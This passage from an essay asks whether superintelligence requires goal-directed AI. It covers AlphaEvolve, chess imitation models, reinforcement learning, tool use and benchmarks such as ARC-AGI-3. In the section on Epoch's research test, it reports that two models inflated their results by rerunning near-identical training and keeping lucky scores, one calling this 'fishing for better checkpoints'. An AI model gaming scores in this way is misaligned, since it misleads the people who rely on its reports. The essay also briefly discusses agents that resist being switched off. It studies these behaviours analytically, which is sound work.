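Within each version, a loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces, set the direction of improvement. Between versions, developers set it by deciding that a network should produce protein shapes directly and, later, that it should handle other molecules. The drug market also influenced the second decision. DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs, and most drugs are small molecules that bind to proteins.

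AlphaFold 2 also learned partly from AI output. DeepMind had a trained version predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, then added its more confident predictions to the training data for the final model. The earlier version helped improve the final one, though its only task was to predict protein shapes.

### Weather forecasting: a loss function that developers had to replace

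For decades, meteorologists improved forecasts mainly by writing better equations, buying faster computers and gathering more observations. DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the next six hours, and repeats this to forecast ten days ahead. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

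GraphCast's loss function was based on squared error, so training favoured blurred forecasts when the outcome was uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 100 millimetres of rain on the north bank or on the south bank, and none on the other. A forecast of 100 for the north and 0 for the south has a squared error of 0 if the rain falls on the north and 20,000 if it falls on the south, or 10,000 on average. A forecast of 50 for both banks describes an outcome that will not happen, but its squared error is always 5,000.

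Developers noticed the blurring and changed what they trained their models to do. GenCast, which DeepMind published in December 2024, produces many sharp forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. It beat the European Centre's own set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The Centre put a learned model into daily operation in February 2025 and added a learned version of its many-forecast system in July. The American weather agency NOAA introduced a model based on GraphCast in December 2025. Both were still running their physics-based models at the start of 2026. NOAA's first version predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the older model but their intensity worse, which gave its developers a problem to work on next.

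The records in game playing, protein prediction and weather forecasting all go well beyond what unaided people can do, and none required a system that wanted to improve. But each system had unusually good feedback to correct it, from the results of games, laboratory measurements of proteins, or the next day's weather. A superintelligence would also have to be good at tasks like drafting a constitution, where reliable feedback may take decades or never come.

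### What natural selection adds

Natural selection has no foresight. It only makes genes that lead to more surviving offspring more common, yet it produced animals that hunt, hide and make plans. So a system built using a simple loss function or test may still have goals.

Ngo drew a stronger conclusion in his comments on Drexler. The only general intelligence we know of is our own, and it belongs to individuals who pursue open-ended goals. He argued that if AI progress is largely a semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as evolution was, we should expect a similar result.

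*The Resource Frame* disputes this analogy by comparing what each process selects. Natural selection works on whole organisms, and an animal that dies has no more offspring, so self-preservation is involved in everything animals evolved to do. Training selects the numbers inside a network by how well they perform a task. The forecast printer's error on last winter's storms would be the same whether or not it would resist being switched off, so training does not select for resistance.

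The essay lists other differences. A dead animal contributes nothing more to evolution, but training uses each error to determine which way to adjust the network. Birds could not pass the design of their wings to bats, whereas researchers can copy one another's inventions within weeks. Drexler thinks AI is more like domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and which often became less able to live in the wild.

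Drexler's comparison with domestic animals partly weakens his case. A sheepdog is useful because it pursues a goal, and changes course when a sheep breaks away. The dog inherited its drives from wolves, and a new network has no such inheritance, but the example shows that selection for usefulness can favour goals as well as discourage them. A travel-booking system that finds another route after a cancellation will please more customers than one that gives up. Drexler accepts that training a system on human behaviour, or training it to act in an environment, can produce goal-directed behaviour. He calls this contingent agency because it depends on developers' choices.

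Goals seem likely to arise where pursuing an outcome raises the score. They would help a flood manager training in thousands of simulated storms, but not a model that developers score only on its predictions for past storms. We cannot determine from Ngo's single example whether general intelligence needs goals, because natural selection gave goals even to animals with very little intelligence.

### AlphaEvolve: AI that improves AI

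In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which borrows the outline of natural selection but uses a language model to suggest the variations. It works like this:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that gives any version a score.
2. A scaffold picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a request.
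3. A Gemini language model reads the request and proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The scaffold saves promising versions, keeping some variety as well as the highest scorers, and returns to step 2.

Google reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another AlphaEvolve result sped up a key calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training.

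The loop was real, but the gain was small. The two figures imply that the calculation took about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5%. It would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaEvolve's improvements to the circuits of production chips, another way AI can speed up later AI.

Similar methods have since beaten expert programmers at this kind of work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a 2026 method called TTT-Discover, which improved a calculation used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version. The experts who had set the problem found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The article contrasts this with a deeper human contribution, a new training method called Muon that came from original mathematical research rather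 than from refining an existing method. In October 2024, Muon cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

### Epoch's test of whole research projects

AlphaEvolve's engineers choose the problem and write the evaluator. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of something harder, whether AI can do a whole research project, from the idea to the result. The research group Epoch AI based the test on a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had not seen the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

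Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to the human result. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Sol's method seems to have come from copying older ones. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. If a score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true level, even if the method does nothing. A score gives improvement a useful direction only if it is hard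 to raise without improving, and Stockfish's developers guard against lucky results by requiring thousands of games before they accept a change.

Both models had an objective and kept working towards a higher score after their first ideas had failed. They failed because they lacked a good new idea and the skill to make it work. More persistence might only have led to more attempts to raise the score by chance.

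Newer models did better, but under easier conditions. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had probably seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies from 2026. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

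Progress has been faster in learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a complex board game. These systems get better while in use, so Drexler's separation of learning from performance is less clear-cut. But a game again provides clear feedback, and learning to play it well doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the game.

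### How fast could the loop run?

Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger versions of existing systems, new methods, and large groups of cooperating AIs. They estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

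Suppose AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else. Each year would bring two years' worth of better algorithms, a factor of 9 instead of 3, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. If the faster growth led to AI that was even better at research, the pace would rise again. In the extreme case, capability might double in two years, then in one, then in six months, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. These doubling times add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite capability.

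Real processes don't grow like that for long. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape, but they write that nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They also note that even an incomplete loop matters, since models already help produce training data for their successors. This arithmetic depends on how much each improvement helps find the next one, whether or not any of the systems has a goal.

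### A goal, or only a score?

In AlphaEvolve, the language model answers one request at a time, the evaluator scores each version, and the scaffold sorts the versions by score. The loop as a whole moves towards higher scores and tries something else when a proposal fails, so it is goal-directed to some degree. But its goal comes from the evaluator, which an engineer wrote and can replace. The loop doesn't try to keep its current evaluator, and it gains nothing by continuing to run when the engineer wants to stop it.

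A score is therefore enough to drive recursive improvement wherever people can write a good one. They can do so for much of AI research, where results such as a program's speed are easy to measure. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI can already automate each one, from 0 to 5. The list looks much like the separate services Drexler had in mind, and developers can automate the tasks one at a time.

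The hard cases are tasks that nobody can reliably evaluate, such as choosing which question is worth a year's work. People now make these judgements themselves. An AI might eventually make them by predicting which projects experts would later value, which is an oracle's job, or by planning and running a long research programme alone, which is closer to an agent's. Epoch's test does not show which would work better, because the models fell short even with a clear score to aim at. But the predictor would have to judge research better than the people whose judgements it had learned from.

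## 2020 to 2025: imitation models that outperform the people they imitate

Training a model to imitate people seems to limit it to their level of skill, since a perfect copy of an average chess player would play average chess. If this limit is real, a system trained only to predict human data could never become superintelligent. Developers would instead have to train systems to achieve results, which would make those systems more likely to have goals.

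Some kinds of data clearly impose no such ceiling, because human records contain more than human judgement. If the river town's logbook gives the water level every morning, a model trained on it has to predict the river, whereas the clerk who kept the log only had to read a gauge. The model could therefore forecast better than the clerk. The ceiling is harder to dismiss when the record consists of people's own decisions, such as which lever the engineer pulled or which move a chess player made, because the model's guess then counts as correct only if it matches what the person did.

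### Why plain imitation never beats the best player

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that imitates decisions can do better than the people it learned from. They call it transcendence when the model's average reward is higher than that of the best expert in its data:

R(model) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k))

Here f₁ to f_k are the experts, and R is the average reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. An "expert" is anyone who supplied data, however unskilled. Training never uses the reward. "Transcendence" here does not have its popular sense of AI or humanity passing into a higher state.

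In their mathematical model, one of the k experts, chosen at random with equal chances, responds to each situation x. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model's probability for each response y is the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y | x) = (1 ÷ k) × (f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x))

Drawing a response from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and letting that person respond, so the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards. If three players have average rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the model gets 0.5. This result, the paper's first proposition, confirms that a model that faithfully reproduces its data can't earn a higher average reward than the best expert.

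### Choosing the most common move

Before drawing a response, a program can adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called the temperature, written τ. Usually, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards 0, the most likely response gets almost all the probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

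Suppose three players each face three chess positions, and each of them blunders in a different one.

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model's probability of the good move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Good move | Good move | 2/3 |
| 2 | Good move | Blunder | Good move | 2/3 |
| 3 | Good move | Good move | Blunder | 2/3 |

Every player gets two positions out of three right. At a temperature of 1, the model also gets two right on average. At 0.5, the odds in favour of the good move rise from 2:1 to 4:1, so the model plays it 80% of the time. At 0.1, the odds are 1,024:1, so the model gets all three positions right almost every time, which no player does.

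Under the second proposition, a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely response beats the best expert. This condition isn't always met. If players A and B both fell into the same trap in position 1, the model would fall into it two times out of three at a temperature of 1 and almost every time at a low temperature.

The third proposition covers a model that learns from a single player. Suppose this player makes the best move 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of 30 legal moves at random. The best move has a probability of 71% and every other move 1%, so at a low temperature the model always plays the best move and therefore plays better than the player it learned from.

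An imitation model can outperform the experts it learned from even if none of them is right most of the time. Suppose two players each find the good move in 45% of games and blunder in the other 55%, but each makes a different blunder. At a low temperature, a model of either player alone would always blunder. A model of both assigns a 45% probability to the good move and 27.5% to each blunder, so at a low temperature it always plays the good move.

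The fourth proposition extends this to specialists. Suppose each of ten players is perfect in a different kind of position and guesses at random in the other nine. In a position with 20 legal moves and one best move, a model that imitates all ten gives the best move a probability of 14.5% and every other move 4.5%. At a low enough temperature, the model picks the best move in every kind of position. This works because random guesses are spread across all the moves. If the nine guessing players had favoured the same bad move, the model would have picked that move instead.

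### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion chess games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained networks with 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to predict each game's text one character at a time. The networks never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500.

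Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it had learned from. Models surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The first model's gain is large. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. But the rating comes from games against a single program, so the model might do better or worse against people.

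To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each of the first model's moves. At the low temperature, the average estimate was 2.15 percentage points higher than for moves drawn at a temperature of 1, and in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders. The model still chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it made fewer mistakes but was still far from perfect play.

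The comparison with a vote also fits a real game less closely than the three-position example. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so there are no other players' moves to count as votes. The model has to treat similar positions alike, and its internal representations did group positions partly by who was winning. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found limits to this in other chess models trained on Lichess games. Those models seemed to follow the rules reliably, but it was much easier to make them break the rules after each side had made 10 to 30 random legal moves, which led to positions unlike those in the training games.

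### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They measured how widely players' choices spread in the same position, on a scale from 0, where everyone makes the same move, to 1, where all legal moves are equally popular. Average diversity was lowest in games by players rated up to 1500 and highest in games by players rated up to 1000. They write that a 1000-rated player may be like a "noisy 1500 rated player", but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. Better players make fewer careless errors that could cancel out, and they are more often held back by weaknesses they share.

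This is plausible, but three datasets are limited evidence, and the measure covers only positions that appear many times. Both successful models stopped near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play much better than that without seeing the board. If so, a larger model might have surpassed the same players.

A simulation supports the role of diversity more directly. Five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading test, but that experiment didn't compare the models with the people whose text they learned from.

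Training a model on its own most likely outputs might produce the same improvement. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) tested something close to this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The model generated text without a prompt and was then trained on that text. It improved at mathematics and code, while training on ordinary text did not have the same effect. The suggested reason is that a model's own text concentrates on what it already considers likely, much as a low temperature does. But the gains were transient except on two reasoning tests, where they levelled off within 20 to 30 passes through the text. We would expect this if the method only strengthens the model's existing preferences among answers.

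### Three ways to surpass the experts

A majority vote helps only when people make different mistakes, but people often share misconceptions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for other ways a model could surpass its sources. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts, so that no model could know the answers in advance. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world, making errors in the process. Language models trained on these paragraphs then had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

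| Method | What the data must be like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts cover the same facts and make independent errors | Over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Selection | Experts write more about what they know | Near-perfect accuracy from enough experts, even when each knew only 1% |
| Generalisation | Enough examples show how to combine facts | 34% on questions no expert could answer, or over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step |

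*Denoising* again works by majority vote. With 100 experts, about 20 give the correct answer to each question. The other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the correct answer usually gets the most votes. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%.

*Selection* drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to respond to every question. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer has the opposite record. Each scores 60% on an even mix of the two. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, on both subjects. It therefore surpasses both experts on the even mix, without lowering the temperature. If each expert wrote half of the text on each subject, the model would score only 60%.

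Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, a and b:

average of [(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

For each question, r is an expert's expected reward and g is the chance that the text about it comes from that expert. The condition is that the better expert on a question tends to be the one who writes about it. In the example, each subject contributes 0.6 × 0.6, so the average is 0.36. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer also knew more about codes than the cryptographer, plain imitation of the two could not beat the lawyer, however much the lawyer wrote.

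Developers can also make the selection explicit. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is at each task. When only one annotator per task was reliable, the method reached 60.44% accuracy in the best case, compared with 48.69% for training that ignored differences in reliability.

*Generalisation* matters most for superintelligence, because it concerns answers that none of the experts know. One expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer won, but neither can say which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts, along with 80,000 examples in which the same expert knew both facts. On new questions that combined different experts' knowledge, it got 34% right. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common award, would have got 20%. Varied phrasing raised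 the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the writer's name before naming the award, it got more than 60%, because each step then needed only a fact that some expert knew.

The proposed explanation is that training favours simple solutions. Storing 54,500 single facts and a rule for joining them takes less space than memorising 80,000 joined facts, provided the rule is short. If so, the model should have learned the rule and answered nearly everything, because it knew the single facts almost perfectly. It scored 34%, which suggests that real training only partly works this way.

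### Imitating people who have goals

Most of the people whose text trains a language model wrote it to achieve something, such as winning an argument or selling a car. A model that predicts their words might also pick up their goals. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that could take the shape of many different agents. The pseudonymous writer Janus developed a similar view in *Simulators* (2022).

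Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both a fox chasing a rabbit and the rabbit running away, without favouring either. Likewise, a program can generate text by repeatedly drawing a word from the model's predictions and adding it to the text, which may come to include a villain with a plan and a detective who foils it. Janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. The characters can have goals but disappear when the scene ends, and the model will continue the detective's story as readily as the villain's.

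Janus draws from this the "prediction orthogonality thesis" that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in chess, Maia-3, which takes both players' ratings as an input and correctly predicts 57.1% of moves in a standard set of human games. It has to predict strong moves for strong players and mistakes for beginners. So a better predictor doesn't always play better chess, and it may answer a question less well than it could if asked differently.

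An agent that wanted its predictions to come true would have reasons to make future text more predictable and to avoid being switched off. Janus sees no reason to expect this from a model like GPT-3. Its training text is fixed, and nobody scores the model on the effects of its outputs, so training never favours a model that influences what it will have to predict. The same applies to the forecast printer. Janus limits the argument to models that do only what their training aimed at, and leaves open whether powerful predictors will be like this.

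Even if this argument holds, such a model could be dangerous, depending on what people connect it to. A simulated engineer has a goal only while the text continues the character, but the model may be able to flood a village in that time.

Janus also argues that a model can learn to do better than the best performance in its data, because a good predictor learns the rules behind all the examples and can apply them to cases that never occurred. Zhang and colleagues point to the Decision Transformer, a method that relies on this. It trains a model on records of past attempts labelled with their scores, then prompts it with a score higher than any in the records. The prompt contains a target, but the model still only predicts which actions would go with it.

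### Where the improvement comes from

None of these experiments needed a model with a goal. At a low temperature, the chess model plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, and that calculation doesn't refer to winning. Good moves are common in the training games because the players were trying to win. If they had all been trying to lose, the same procedure could have produced a model better at losing than any of them. The players' aims set the direction in which the model improved, much as the weather office set the direction for the forecast printer.

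This is a counterexample to the idea that a system must have goals to surpass the people it learned from, but it falls well short of refuting the claim that superintelligence requires goal-directed agency. A model that beats every player in a weak group is not superhuman, because many people outside the group play better. Developers who wanted to get superhuman chess by removing errors would have to start with the best players, who make fewer errors and may have more of them in common. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

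Selection goes further by giving a model a wider range of skills than almost any person has. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is equally competent at cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. But a model that always gave the best specialist's answer would only match the specialists, which is not enough for Bostrom's definition. Combining the specialists' knowledge could help the model outperform them, though the experiment that tested this was small and only partly successful. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had.

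Stronger chess programs have combined imitation with search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program trained on 91 million human games. Allie played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, a level reached by only about one Lichess player in 250, but it needed a search that looked ahead and favoured moves likely to win. Versions without the search matched these opponents much less closely. The network had learned only from people, and the search supplied the goal, as the loop did for the river-town engineer.

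Monroe and colleagues trained the same network design on two sets of games. The version trained on human games became Maia-3. The version trained on games that the program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself learned to imitate Leela's choices, and it raised the full program's strength by more than 100 rating points. Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments using networks of this design. Both versions learned by imitation, but the second imitated a program that had become superhuman through reinforcement learning, in games where it searched for winning moves.

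## 2023 to 2026: what training models to act has added to their abilities

The chess network that learned from Leela had a superhuman program to imitate, but language models had mostly human text. To get beyond what models could learn from that text, developers trained them by trial and error. Gwern had predicted that this would work, writing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem".

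Developers now usually start by training a model to imitate text. They then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and on long tasks in which it uses software tools. Only the tasks with tools teach the model to affect anything beyond its own text.

### Rewarding correct answers

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to an algebra problem, and a checking program finds that 4 end in the right answer. Training then makes the steps in those 4 more likely and the steps in the other 12 less likely. The model learns from which of its own attempts worked, so it doesn't need a human solution to copy.

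*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports an unusually clean test of this method. The company took a network that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a set format. The network's first-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, for much the same reason that a low temperature improved the chess models.

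The network's solutions also grew much longer during training. It began checking its steps and starting again when an approach failed, although DeepSeek's engineers had given it no examples of this at that stage. Gwern counts deciding to spend longer on a hard input as an action, so this is close to what the essay predicted.

Chollet's puzzles show a similar gap. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the latest models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on his 2019 puzzle set. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the first language models to make real progress on it. According to the foundation, such models can automate a field if they have already learned enough about it from imitation training and if results in that field can be checked exactly.

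The second condition may explain where AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no speed-up on a test that gave models no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for that test, so it could easily have missed a change.

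A model that learned algebra this way can still be a tool. It acted by trial and error during training, but afterwards it prints a solution and stops, like the forecast printer.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether this training creates new abilities at all. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

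1 − (1 − p)^k

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt. With enough attempts, the original models solved more of the problems. Invented figures for one easy and one hard problem show how this can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Hard problem, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 11% | 45% |
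| Average, 200 attempts | 99% | 50% |

Training has reinforced a method that works on the easy problem, and the model no longer tries the unusual approach that occasionally solved the hard one. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models sometimes produced the same solutions as the trained models. But imitating a stronger model's solutions did give a model new ways of reasoning. This fits poorly with Gwern's prediction, because here imitation extended what a model could do and trial and error did not.

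One reply was that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, and on that measure the trained models stayed ahead. Nvidia researchers replied with a longer experiment, *ProRL* (2025). After more than 2,000 training steps on a wide mix of tasks, their model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

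*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training in a planned order, usually from easier problems to harder ones. To see why the order could matter, suppose a problem takes six steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. If it first practises on problems that need only one of the steps, until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 53% of the time.

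The original model gave the solution a probability of one in a million, so it "contained" the solution only in the sense that a machine typing random letters contains every proof ever written. The practical questions are how many attempts a system needs and whether anything can recognise the right one. Yue and colleagues probably described typical training in early 2025 correctly, but the later experiments suggest that the limit they found came from how developers trained models at the time.

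The dispute matters for the necessity claim because there are other ways to make a model reliable. A scaffold could draw 200 solutions from a purely imitative model and keep one that passes a check, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. That would be slow and expensive, and it would fail where no check exists, a limitation it shares with reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

### Using tools over many steps

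A language model uses a tool by writing a request, such as a short program. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the output and decides what to do next. A model fixing a bug this way might read a dozen files, change two of them, run the tests and find that a different test now fails. In training, a reward at the end makes the whole sequence of choices more or less likely, including the choice to run the tests.

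Models score much higher on some tests when they can use tools. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model correctly answered about 25% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools. With web search and the ability to run programs, it correctly answered about 35%.

A newer test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect from web search alone. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a specialist in a neighbouring field much longer. One is to calculate the size of the dominant disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which requires a numerical simulation. Each model attempted the set once with web search and once without.

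| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The five models together gave 177 correct answers with web search and 174 without it. With only one run of each kind, a difference that small could be chance. GLM did worse with web search, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from published papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the literature. That knowledge presumably came mainly from imitation training.

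GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score cost less than $3 per problem. Astra failed one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. The examiners at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong too, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra had been right.

The models did act while taking this test. They wrote programs, ran them, read the results and corrected their mistakes. Every model could do this with or without web access, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done without tools. But a model that runs a simulation to find a number affects little beyond its own computer. Karnofsky's tool could do the same if its calculation step were allowed to run several programs in a row.

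Chandra and colleagues stress that calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something to calculate. In their experience, current models choose new problems poorly and get absorbed in details that physicists find dull. The models were also not good at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting, as a good physicist would. These are specialists' impressions, which they say they can't quantify.

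### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the aim and carry out a plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

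The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who have never seen the game either:

score for a level = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 20 moves, a model that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the baseline. A model that finishes every level by blind trial and error can therefore still get a low score.

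| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the official or standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported both November scores that month. A model that finished every level with about an eighth more moves than the human baseline would score 79%, so Fable 5.2's score of 79% does not mean that it failed a fifth of the games.

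Much of a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on what it can remember. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. On another set-up, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% and used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model finished all six levels of one game when its reasoning was kept and long histories were summarised. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official set-up.

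So a model can look incapable of pursuing an aim over many moves when the scaffold is discarding most of its reasoning. The foundation found something similar in March with a more specialised scaffold. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game it scored 0% with or without it, so the scaffold's strategy did not work there.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one. On the standard set-up, it scored 38.6% at medium effort, for about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort, for about $26,000. The maximum-effort run cost less because it took fewer moves. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. It still had to explore, because nobody can deduce what an unlabelled key does, but a better predictor needed less exploration.

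The foundation lists goal-setting among the skills it tests, and says that a player must choose a target from "its own intrinsic drive" and clues in the game. The official instructions require less than this, because they begin by telling the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model still has to discover what counts as winning, as the flood manager might have to discover which gate protects the market square, but a person has already given it the aim.

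### Tasks that take people days

The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can be before models usually fail at it. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. METR then fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may need far less time.

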